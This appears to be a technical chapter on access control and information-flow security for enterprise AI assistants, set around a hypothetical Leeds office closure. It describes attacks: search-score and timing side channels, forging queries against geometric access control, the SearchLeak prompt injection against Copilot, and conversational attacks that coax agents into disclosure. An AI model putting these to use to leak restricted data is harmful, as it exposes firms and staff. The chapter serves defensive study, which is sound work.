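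A proof of noninterference covers only what it defines as an observation. *MMLA* (2026), a proposed multi-tenant memory system, proves that one tenant's actions leave another's observations unchanged. It defines an observation as the authorised rows in a tenant's own partition, so the theorem does not cover response times.

### How closed files can still affect an answer

Restricted passages can affect how open ones are ranked, even when a filter removes every restricted passage from the results. Keyword search gives rare words more weight, and many systems count how rare a word is across the whole store. A common formula is ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number containing the word. Suppose the Leeds store has 1,000 passages and ten of the open ones contain "closure". If no restricted passage uses the word, its weight is ln(1000/10) = 4.6. If 90 restricted passages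 also use it, the weight is ln(1000/100) = 2.3. The word then adds half as much to the open passages' scores, which may change their order.

This would hardly alter a single answer, but it can expose what hidden documents say. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) attacked Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used search engines, as a legitimate user whose permissions the engines enforced correctly. By comparing the scores of many queries, they recovered words from hidden documents and sometimes the approximate text. The team leader would find this much harder because she does not see scores and cannot write the assistant's searches.

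Row-level security has a similar weakness, because response times can reveal information about hidden rows. The database can apply the access policy before or after it runs the query. For simple comparisons, both orders return the same rows, and PostgreSQL may run the query first because that is faster. A query that matches hidden rows then takes slightly longer, since the database has to check and discard them. Espiritu and Cash used these differences to reconstruct entire hidden rows.

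Forcing PostgreSQL to apply the policy first closes this channel but often makes it read the whole table. The attacker again needs to choose the queries sent to the database, which an assistant's users usually cannot do, and the seconds a model spends writing would probably hide the timing difference. The risk is greater for analysts who query the same database directly. A separate index avoids both problems because it contains no hidden rows to count or time.

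If the system caches its answer to a director's question about next year, the team leader may receive the February date when she asks the same question later, because the gate never checks her access. Each saved answer needs its own label restricting it to people who may read every source behind it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in tool-using AI systems, describes a subtler case in which researchers recovered large parts of other users' questions through an efficiency optimisation in a shared model service. The review advises avoiding any shared state between tenants where possible.

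**Summaries, links and embeddings.** An automatic digest of the week's documents can contain restricted information even if it is stored in an unrestricted folder, so it should inherit the strictest of its sources' labels. Some systems also follow links between documents and can reach a closed document from an open one, so one defence that Xu and colleagues describe checks permissions at every link. Embeddings, the vectors that represent passages, are derived data too, and a program can sometimes reconstruct text from them. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which vectors marked as deleted stayed in the index and could still be used to reconstruct text until someone rebuilt the index. Reconstruction mainly helps an intruder or a database operator, since ordinary requesters never receive the vectors.

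**Memory and stale permissions.** A finance manager who leaves the closure team may still have the February date in her conversation history. She was allowed to see it when she searched but no longer is, so the system must check her current permissions each time it uses a remembered item. Copied access lists cause the same problem when they are out of date. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's access data and updating its vector when the two were stored separately. A firm that copies its access lists overnight could have a gap of a day.

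If the firm has trained the model on its own files, including the closure plan, then the plan has influenced the model's weights, and blocking retrieval cannot undo that.

Permitted documents can also reflect the closure. For example, the staffing policy might record a hiring round that the firm cancelled because of the closure. Inferring the closure from these documents does not invalidate the argument, because noninterference takes the permitted documents as given.

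### Access rules built into the embeddings

The designs so far keep the access rule beside the vectors, whereas geometric access control builds it into the vectors themselves. Each policy has a secret transformation, which a trusted server applies to the vectors of every passage under that policy and every question from its authorised readers. The database stores only transformed vectors. Rotating a question and a passage the same way preserves their similarity, while rotating them differently makes them look unrelated.

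One version also adds a marker of length M to each vector, pointing in a different direction for each policy. Let s be the original similarity between a question and a passage, and c their similarity after different rotations. Both lie between −1 and 1. Nouyep and colleagues show that the stored vectors then have these similarities:

- Same policy: (s + M²)/(1 + M²)
- Different policies: c/(1 + M²)

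If M² is greater than 2, every passage under the reader's policy ranks above every other passage. With M = 2, for example, passages under the policy score at least 0.6 and the others at most 0.2. This guarantees only the order. If the policy covers three passages and the search returns five, the last two will be closed to the reader unless the system also sets a minimum score.

In tests, every search returned a closed document when there was no gate, and none did with any of three published methods or a combination of two of them. The protection was weaker against someone who could inspect the database. The researchers grouped the stored vectors by policy almost perfectly, without any key. They also tested an attacker who had obtained pairs of original and transformed vectors. With 200 to 400 pairs, the attacker could undo the transformation well enough for searches to return at least 80%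 of the original top ten results. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could forge questions that retrieved another policy's documents.

These attacks require unusual access. A user has to collude with the database operator to get the pairs, and also has to bypass the trusted server to submit a forged question. The tests used research software that is not known to be in any commercial product. Ordinary filtering also exposes a document's policy to the operator, because the labels are stored beside the vectors. The results therefore matter most to a firm that chose geometric access control because it does not trust whoever runs its database.

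They also show that the number of closed documents a system returns can reveal little about it. With a marker setting designed for a different measure of similarity, one method still returned no closed documents, but its recall fell to 0.02, meaning it found almost none of the documents it should have.

### Where a gate stands and how it decides

A correctly placed gate can still make bad decisions. ARBITER, which Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to filter what each role may receive. According to Liu and colleagues, it was right for 85% of 389 queries and wrong for about 58. Its F1 score was 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Neither measure shows how many of the mistakes released restricted information and how many blocked readers entitled to an answer.

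ARBITER is structural in that the component making the decision is separate from the model that writes the answer. But the noninterference argument also requires the gate to exclude every closed passage, and a language model that reads and judges passages can't guarantee that, because its decisions, like refusals, can vary with wording. Another learned filter in the survey had a recall of only 74.35% when users left the project's name out of their questions, as the team leader does by asking about next year without mentioning the closure project.

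*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues for keeping access decisions deterministic and outside any language model. A deterministic gate still depends on correct labels, and it needs a rule for documents that have none. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing labels from some of their documents. When the gate allowed unlabelled documents through, 12.5% of the forbidden ones passed. When it blocked them, none did, and scores for ordinary answers across four models fell slightly, from 0.250–0.369 to 0.226–0.349.

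A learned filter may still catch something the labels missed, such as a confidential date copied into the staffing policy. The safe arrangement is to run the deterministic gate first and let the learned filter only remove passages from what is left. Its mistakes might then hide the budget deadlines from the team leader, but they could not give her a document that the gate had excluded.

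## Information-flow control: following restricted text through an agent's steps

A gate at retrieval checks whether the requester may read a document, but not where the text goes afterwards. A director of the Leeds firm may read the closure plan, so the gate lets it into her assistant's context. If the assistant then emails a summary to all staff, the plan has leaked even though the gate worked correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues more generally that access limits control whether an agent can obtain information, and that something else has to control how the agent uses it.

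### SearchLeak

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that one click by an employee could have let an attacker take emails, meeting details, private files and one-time sign-in codes. The flaw combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web-security faults, which let the results leave Microsoft's systems.

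The attacker could reach whatever the signed-in employee could, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Copilot's permission check could work correctly without stopping the attack, because the employee was entitled to the files and the attacker received them through her. In Leeds, a new recruit's click would have exposed the staffing policy, while a director's could have exposed the board minutes.

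Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it had no evidence of malicious use. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports three more such flaws, which Microsoft fixed between September and November.

### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control attaches a label to every value a system handles, such as a document, a draft or an email address. When the system makes a new value from old ones, the new value gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that respects all of them. A gate compares a value's label with its destination before the value leaves the system.

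If the label is a tier, the join is the higher tier. If it is a set of permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the sets, because someone may read a summary of two documents only if they may read both. For a value z derived from x and y:

- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- the gate lets z go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(z)

Suppose the director asks the assistant to read the closure plan, use it and the staffing policy to draft a memo about next year, and email the memo to all employees. Let P be the people on the plan's access list (the executives and the project team) and A be all employees.

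| Step | Tier | Permitted readers | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the closure plan | Confidential | P | Allow, since the director is in P |
| Draft the memo | Higher of confidential and internal: confidential | P ∩ A = P | None needed, since nothing leaves |
| Email the memo to all staff | Confidential | P | Block, since A is not a subset of P |

The gate would block a memo because the plan was in the context when the model wrote it, regardless of the memo's content. It would therefore stop a paraphrase of the closure date as surely as a quotation, along with the odd advice about a trainee's contract that an output filter might miss. But it would also block a harmless memo about hiring rounds. The gate applies Bell and LaPadula's "no write down" rule to individual values.

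A join can exclude people who could read one of the sources. If the memo also drew on the board minutes, only people on both access lists could read it. The project team would lose access, and so would the company secretary unless she counts as an executive.

Confidentiality labels don't record whether an outsider influenced the agent, so many systems add an integrity label, which marks each value as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived even partly from an untrusted source is untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine the two labels in two rules:

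- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential step only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.
- **Permitted flow:** text may go out only if every recipient may read it.

The trusted-action rule stops a supplier's brochure from making the assistant send an email. But on its own, it would let the closure memo go to all staff, because the request came from the director, a trusted user. Costa and colleagues point out that one can assume such a release is intentional. That makes sense for a personal mailbox, whose owner may share her own mail, but a director may have no authority to announce a closure. The Leeds firm therefore needs the permitted-flow rule even for requests from trusted users.

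It also needs to treat the assistant's reply as an outgoing message. Costa and colleagues check labels before tool calls but not before replies to the user, which they regard as harmless because they assume one trusted user. They note that the check can cover every action, as it must when directors and recruits share an assistant.

### Planning without reading the data

A simple agent with these rules soon becomes useless. Everything it writes after reading the closure plan inherits the plan's label, and reading even one outside email bars it from taking any consequential action.

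FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping restricted or untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. If the director asks for a summary of the closure plan to go to the project team, FIDES can handle it as follows:

1. A tool fetches the plan. Its label is more restrictive than the label of the planning model's context, so the system stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
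2. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. The quarantined model has no tools. Its summary goes into a new variable, which carries the joined label.
3. The planning model proposes an email containing the new variable.
4. Ordinary code looks up the variable's label, compares it with the recipients and either sends the email or blocks it.

The planning model has not read the plan, so it can still write to all staff about the car park. If it cannot plan without a variable's contents, it may open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

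CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), makes a similar division. Its planning model turns the user's request into a Python program, and a quarantined model processes the untrusted data while that program runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the gate consists of Python functions that inspect a proposed tool call and return a decision with a reason. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a function that could stop an email sending a confidential document to an unauthorised person.

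According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan cannot depend on the results of tool calls, whereas FIDES can inspect a result, but doing so makes its context more restricted. *CaMeLoT* adds that CaMeL's policies apply to each call separately, which makes rules about a sequence of calls hard to express.

### Results on attacks and ordinary tasks

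Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. They compared it with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the model's context, and ran each agent with and without the gate's policy checks. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o. The completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
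|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The injection counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks.

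The security came from the checks, which also stopped every attack on the basic agent. The checks reduced the number of tasks completed, and hiding text in variables recovered some of that loss. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed about 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES with checks completed 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap between FIDES and the basic agent under checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the trusted-action rule forbids.

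The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. A firm can't label its fields this way because it doesn't know which ones future attacks will use. We can also learn little about the closure memo from the experiment, because the attacks came from outsiders and FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential.

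*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as modest. Kolluri and colleagues, however, report that such defences, including CaMeL and FIDES, can lose up to 30% of completed tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps in CaMeL's security: it trusts the user's initial prompt, an attacker can still distort its output, and side channels can reveal information.

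### What a blocked path can still reveal

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's labelled planning loop has a property called explicit secrecy. This means that, for a given sequence of agent actions, the text that reaches unauthorised people does not depend on the secret data. Noninterference would also require the sequence of actions not to depend on the secret data.

The difference matters if, for example, the director asks the assistant to order new desks for every office that will still be open in the summer. The assistant reads the closure plan and orders none for Leeds. It has sent no restricted text, and the gate has no Leeds order to check, but an office manager there who was expecting desks may work out why none are coming.

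Costa and colleagues reject noninterference as too restrictive, because it would ban almost any outwardly visible action after the agent had read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for a formal model of agents with labels, but the theorem does not establish whether a firm could tolerate the restrictions.

### Fewer needless blocks

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are unfair to agents with gates because they compare them with agents that never ask for approval. Many real products ask for the user's approval before consequential steps, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break the policy. The researchers therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals, and the total number of approvals in the tasks it completes.

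The Prudentia agent adds planning to FIDES. Earlier planning models often ran into the gate's rules unnecessarily because they did not know them. Prudentia's model receives the rules and the labels, and must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to vouch for an untrusted document once, so approving an email that contains ten errands can replace approving ten separate actions.

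On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The gate did not change, so a planning mistake can cause a needless block or approval request but cannot get a forbidden message past the policy. The approval count assumes a person would approve every request in a successful task. It measures how often the agent would interrupt someone but doesn't test whether that person would decide well.

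### Labels that last from Monday to Thursday

An assistant may save a summary of the closure plan on Monday and use it on Thursday, when the director asks the assistant to send "the Leeds notes" to the department heads. If the system saves the summary without its label, the gate will have no label to check on Thursday.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with its label. A later planning model sees a description of the stored item but not its contents. When the agent uses the item, the system restores the label and applies the same rules as before. SPA also makes the model write its whole plan before any tool runs, then checks every flow in the plan, including conditional steps. If the plan fails, SPA stops, so the model cannot keep adjusting a plan until it passes.

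Attacks succeeded in 0.0% of cases on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. However, the flow checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version. This was mainly because the integrity rules rejected plans that passed outside information to sensitive tools, including normal office tasks such as paying an emailed invoice.

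A stored label should refer to the plan's current access list, not to Monday's names, since people may leave the project team before Thursday.

### What the critics of FIDES get right

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested agents against attackers who sent ordinary-looking requests. One kind of attack, which presented disclosure as shared work, obtained 52.2% of the sensitive items even when the agent's detailed prompt required it to check identity and consent. The researchers conclude that the rule must be enforced outside the conversation, because an attacker who controls the conversation can stop the model from detecting that a rule applies.

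In the published design of FIDES, the model proposes a tool call and ordinary code checks the labels before the call runs, so the model can propose a forbidden email but cannot send it. This contradicts Shim and colleagues, who include FIDES in their criticism and claim that the model does all the policy enforcement. They did not test FIDES, partly because they could not connect it to their benchmark.

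Their point about whom FIDES trusts is better. FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, but the attackers they consider talk to the agent directly. If a developer passed these attackers' messages to FIDES as user messages, their requests would pass the trusted-action rule, and only the permitted-flow rule could block them. The Leeds team leader is in the same position, because she is a legitimate user who must not learn about the closure.

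Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that FIDES flags a route from a source to an outlet without establishing that the source's content travelled along it. They also argue that it misses cases where the content influences the agent's decisions or is reused across sessions. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, FIDES detected such flows with an F1 score of 0.522, compared with 0.928 for their tool, NeuroTaint.

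The first complaint describes a deliberate choice. FIDES treats a model's output as something that may depend on anything in its context, so it sometimes blocks harmless text but does not need to detect paraphrases. NeuroTaint makes finer distinctions by comparing meanings and checking whether an action would have happened without a given source. It does this after the agent has run, so it can help an investigator but cannot stop an email from being sent.

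The complaint about decisions is only partly right. If the planning model reads an untrusted page and then calls a different tool, FIDES labels that call untrusted, and the trusted-action rule can block it. But FIDES does not catch information revealed by the pattern of actions, as with the missing desks. The complaint about sessions applies to any deployment that discards labels when a session ends, which is the problem SPA addresses.

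### When every label becomes restricted

A join never makes a label less restrictive. If an assistant reads the closure plan in the morning and a medical file in the afternoon, only people cleared for both may read what it writes next, and there may be no such people. This buildup of restrictions, called label spread or label creep, is severe with language models because they mix all their inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separating the influence of each input as an unsolved research problem.

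The simplest remedy is to start each task with an empty context. The director's memo about hiring rounds needs only the staffing policy, so an assistant that never opened the closure plan could write the memo and send it to everyone. Within a task, FIDES's variables also keep restricted text out of the context.

Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label. This is safer than asking a model which documents it used and removing the labels of the others, because the model doesn't see the excluded messages when it generates the new answer.

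### Who may release a summary

The firm will eventually have to tell its staff about Leeds. The announcement will derive from the confidential plan, so the join would keep it confidential for ever. Declassification is the authorised release of such a text under a less restrictive label. It is an exception to the ordinary rules, and the system's guarantee depends on who or what can grant it.

Code can apply a fixed rule that releases an answer if its form limits how much it can reveal. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a short list, and can record that limit in the label. A policy may then treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text. This works well against injection, since an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one word. But it protects short secrets badly, because one yes-or-no answer can reveal whether the Leeds office is closing,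 and four can distinguish 16 possibilities, enough to identify the month it closes.

If a person approves releases, it should be whoever the firm has put in charge of the closure plan, because the right to read a document does not include the right to release it. Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. They prefer approval of individual tool calls, where the person can consider a particular message and its recipients. Even then, people misunderstand permission prompts, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests wear them down. Requiring approval for every release can guarantee that nothing leaves without it, but not that the approver noticed a hint of the plan in the message.

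FlowSeal, a system by Shim and colleagues, labels records using ownership data from the mailbox or document store. Its code intercepts every attempt to write or share, allowing text to reach trusted recipients and blocking it for blacklisted ones. For everyone else, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns a one-word verdict.

The researchers measured how much depends on that model by replacing its verdict with a fixed answer. The leak rates below are for the attack presented as shared work.

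| Arrangement | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always blocks | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always approves | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |

In this test every recipient was unknown, and the record owners ignored all requests for permission. The checking model therefore accounted for nearly all the useful work that got through and most of the protection. The 1.3% is puzzling because a checker that always blocks should let nothing out. The model that scored the leaks may have made mistakes, or the interceptor may not have covered every route.

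The full system also blocked too much. In a separate test where the owners agreed to legitimate requests, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the authorised records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the defences that relied on prompts or a model-based filter. Shim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the agent asking for consent less often.

Under their confidentiality theorem, text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised destination only if the checker wrongly approves it. This guarantee is limited, because wrong approval is the failure a firm would worry about. Using the checker still has advantages over relying on the model to protect the text itself, because code calls the checker for every message to an unknown recipient and does not show it the conversation in which someone may have misled the agent. But the checker's main weakness is detecting paraphrases, and a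 requester can influence the text it checks. As with refusal, a long run of correct verdicts cannot prove that the next one will be correct.

A firm can keep the stronger guarantee if the checking model can block a release but not approve one. The model could draft the Leeds announcement and point out sentences that reveal too much. The person responsible for the plan would then approve the exact wording and the recipients, and the gate would send that text only to those people. If the assistant changed a word after approval, the gate would need a new approval before sending the text.

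## Access control inside the model's weights and activations

The gates described so far check labelled text, either passages entering the context or outgoing messages. They offer little protection if the firm has trained the model on the closure plan.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn a context into probabilities for the next word, to make the training text more probable. If the training files say that the Leeds office closes in February, "February" becomes a more likely continuation whenever someone mentions the closure. Every requester uses the same weights, so the team leader could get the date from a model whose context contains only her question. An access check at retrieval can't prevent this because the model doesn't need to retrieve the plan, and deleting the plan from the store doesn't change the weights.

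Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, measured how strongly a model can memorise such text. They planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in the training text for each access level, then fine-tuned a small model on all of it. When the training text was film reviews, the model typically gave only about one in 270 million seven-word phrases a higher probability than the planted one. A secret that appears once would be memorised less strongly, but a closure date may appear in a plan, in minutes and in dozens of emails.

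Labeling the model's output does not solve the problem either. The weights derive from every training document, so under the join rule every answer would carry the labels of all those documents. Only someone cleared for the whole training set could read any answer, even one about the car park.

The simplest remedy is to leave restricted files out of training and rely on retrieval. But Segal and colleagues point out that retrieval alone may not teach a model an organisation's writing style or specialist vocabulary, so some firms will still want to train on their own files.

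### What least privilege asks of a model

Security engineers follow a principle of least privilege, which grants each request only the access it needs. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply it to a model's internal computation. They define privilege as the set of computations the model can reach while it answers, and ask four things of a least-privilege model:

1. The operator can set privilege precisely and reverse the setting, using a single system.
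2. Lowering privilege puts some computations out of reach, instead of teaching the model to decline.
3. The trade-off between privilege and usefulness is stable enough to plan around.
4. Lowering privilege affects some tasks more than others.

A monitor collects information about each request, an allocator chooses a privilege level, and an enforcer applies it inside the model. Their enforcer replaces a large table of weights, W, with the product of two narrower tables, B and A, and uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

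W(g) = B_g A_g

Lowering g shrinks the range of calculations the model can perform. It made a billion-parameter model worse at checking whether brackets balance, especially in the hardest cases. In a model half that size, lowering g in selected layers reduced chemistry scores but largely preserved scores in other subjects.

However, the closure date is a single fact, whereas chemistry is a broad ability. The weights that remain at a low setting were also trained on the whole collection, so the formula does not guarantee that they do not contain the date. Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompting or further training may recover what the enforcer suppresses. Some of their allocators raise privilege when the model is uncertain. For confidential files, the requester's rights would have to cap that privilege, because asking a hard question does not entitle the team leader to more access.

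The second requirement, that restricted knowledge be unreachable in the computation that serves an unauthorised requester, matters most for confidentiality. Using separate weights for each group of documents can meet it. DOMBA leaves the knowledge in one of two models and limits its effect on the answer. Methods that steer a model's activations, or train it to reason about permission, leave the knowledge reachable and depend on learned behaviour, as refusal does.

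### One adapter per access domain

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate adapter for each security domain, a group of documents that require identical credentials. An adapter is a small set of added weights that can learn from new text while the original model stays fixed. Each adapter is trained only on examples from its own domain. When a requester asks a question, the surrounding system authenticates her, looks up her domains in a list she cannot edit, and switches on the matching adapter.

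Under one definition, enforcement is correct if every answer uses only weights from the requester's domains and weights unaffected by any domain. Training on the closure plan then cannot influence the answers the team leader gets, because her adapter would be the same whatever the plan contained. Retrieved text still needs a separate access check.

The design is harder to apply when someone is allowed to read several domains. Jayaraman and colleagues tested three ways of combining domains, using Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The gap below is the difference in accuracy between the right adapter and one for other domains when the requester is allowed to read two domains. A wide gap means the adapter has learned its own material well.

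| Method | How it works | Accuracy gap | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Runs the permitted adapters together and averages their effects | 20 points | Performance collapses beyond two domains |
| Merge | Combines the adapters' weights in advance | 18 points | Performance declines as domains are added |
| Union | Trains a new adapter on each permitted combination | 59 points | Much more training |

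With n domains, Union may need up to 2ⁿ adapters. The four Leeds documents allow 16 combinations, but the firm has at most five kinds of reader, so it would need at most five adapters. Staff changes are easy, because a finance manager who leaves the closure team just gets a different adapter. Changing a document's access list takes more work, because the firm has to retrain the adapter for every kind of reader that gains or loses access. If the firm checked access at retrieval instead, it would only have to edit the document's label.

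Jayaraman and colleagues audit the system by checking whether an observer can tell which adapter is active from the probabilities the model gives to known training text. In most tests with one domain per user, the observer could do so almost perfectly. This result confirms that the system switches adapters, but the audit would probably miss a single misfiled document. If someone put the closure plan among the staff training files, the staff adapter would still differ clearly from the directors'. The case for the design therefore depends on keeping the training data separate and labelling each document with the right domain.

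Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, criticize separate adapters because models using them still answered many questions correctly for people who lacked permission. Some of those questions came from MMLU, a public exam covering 57 subjects, on which Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% before any training on the test material. A correct answer to one of these questions is therefore weak evidence of a leak, since the model may have been able to give it without the restricted files.

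### Two models, only one of which has learned the secret

Separate training leaves each model with less text to learn from. Segal and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. They tested on recipes, with each type of dish representing an access level. One model trained on everything scored 15.6, while separate models averaged 27.9. DOMBA, which uses the whole collection, scored 16.9.

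DOMBA divides the access levels into two groups and trains one model on each. To serve a level, it further trains the model from the group that doesn't include that level on the level's documents, so that both models have learned what the requester may know. Levels that share secrets must be in the same group, so in Leeds the closure plan and the board minutes would have to be grouped together.

Both models then assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. DOMBA divides each probability by that model's typical probability (the geometric mean over the whole vocabulary). For each token, it keeps the smaller of the two results, then rescales the kept values to add up to 1.

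Suppose the text so far is "The Leeds office closes in" and only Model 1 has learned the plan. Both models have a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. For simplicity, suppose they differ only in that Model 1 gives "February" a higher probability and lowers the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. A typical token other than "February" has a probability of 0.001% in Model 2 and about a tenth of that in Model 1.

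| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: probability | 90% | 0.53% |
| Model 2: probability | 5% | 5% |
| Model 1: multiple of typical | 855,000 | 5,000 |
| Model 2: multiple of typical | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Smaller multiple | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DOMBA: probability | 5% | 5% |

The secret has disappeared from the combined prediction. A plain average would have given "February" 47.5%. Taking the smaller of the two raw probabilities and rescaling would have given it 33%, because Model 1's high probability for "February" lowers its probability for every other token. Dividing by the typical probability corrects for this.

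Real models also assign different probabilities to ordinary words, so the protection is weaker than in the example. Segal and colleagues prove that a token's multiple under the combined model is at most γ times its multiple under either model alone. If D is the average (again a geometric mean) factor by which the two models' multiples differ, then γ ≤ √D. They prove that no other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower limit. The largest increase they observed with DOMBA and its close variants was a factor of 4.69, compared with about 13 billion when they averaged the probabilities.

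The bound covers one token at a time, and small increases can multiply over a sentence. The bound protects a secret only if one of the models hasn't learned it. If a manager has copied the February date into the staffing policy, and that policy is in the other group, both models will give "February" a high probability, so the smaller of the two values will also be high.

DOMBA still leaked a little information about the secrets in tests. An attack designed to distinguish real sensitive phrases from substitutes scored 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on film reviews, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 against a single model trained on everything. DOMBA also has to run two models for every answer, and the experiments used a 2018 model with 117 million parameters, far smaller than those a firm would use now.

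### Training the model to check permission first

Chain-of-Authorization puts the requester's permission labels in the system prompt and trains the model to write out an authorization decision before it answers. The model writes which permissions the question, the retrieved passages or the tool require, then which ones the requester has, and finally whether they match. The training examples include requesters with the right permission, the wrong permission and no permission, and the examples for the last two groups end in refusal.

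Li and colleagues tested this on five datasets. The accuracy figures below are for authorised requests to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks.

| Dataset | What the permission controls | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chain-of-Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in the weights | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge in the weights | 69.5% | 62.9% |
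| SQuAD | Passages in the context | 89.5% | 86.1% |
| CovidQA | Passages in the context | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Mobile-Actions | Phone functions | 95.3% | 95.0% |

The trained models refused nearly all unauthorised requests, whereas ordinary fine-tuned models refused almost none. On WMDP, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time against the trained Llama or Mistral models. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, given the same training, failed more often. When the requester had only public permission, it failed in 6.5% of cases without any attack and in 9.1% under the most successful attack.

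The written decision affects the answer. When the researchers inserted a false mismatch into the reasoning for an authorised request, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. A false match would presumably release the knowledge, which is still in the weights.

The rule also handles mixed documents poorly, because it permits an answer only if the requester may access everything in the context that the answer requires. If the model classified the closure plan as necessary for answering the team leader's question, it would withhold the budget deadlines from her too. Its written reasoning would also have to stay hidden from her, since it could reveal which permission she lacked.

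### Steering the model's activations

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces activations, lists of numbers that the next layer uses. Instructions about different permission levels shift these activations in different directions. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to adjust the activations as the model writes.

Let h be the activations at one layer, and let R pick out a few directions related to permission. Permit learns an adjustment ψ for each permission level and applies it with strength α:

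h′ = h + αRᵀ(ψ(Rh) − Rh)

Everything in h outside those directions stays the same at that layer. The offset version of ψ can shift and mix the selected values, while the gated version can only scale them down.

Sun and colleagues tested Permit on MedicalSys, a set of about 16,000 medical and administrative documents, with four permission levels for each of four roles. The restricted text was in the model's context, so the test covers how the model uses supplied documents, not secrets it learned in training. F1 scores the permitted facts in the answers, not the refusals. ControlNet is an earlier steering method.

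| Method | Llama: leaks | Llama: F1 | Qwen: leaks | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rule | 96.8% | 85.3% | 97.0% | 77.3% |
| Rule in the prompt | 9.0% | 83.2% | 42.2% | 53.8% |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 61.6% | 17.7% | 61.7% |
| Permit, offset | 0.0% | 82.8% | 2.5% | 80.4% |
| Permit, gated | 0.1% | 81.9% | 11.0% | 71.1% |

The offset version gave the best balance on both models, and on Llama it was almost as useful as a rule in the prompt. Simple attacks, such as a requester claiming to be an administrator, raised its leakage on Llama from zero to 1.0%, compared with 14.0% for the rule in the prompt. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and recommend adding Permit to existing access control rather than replacing it.

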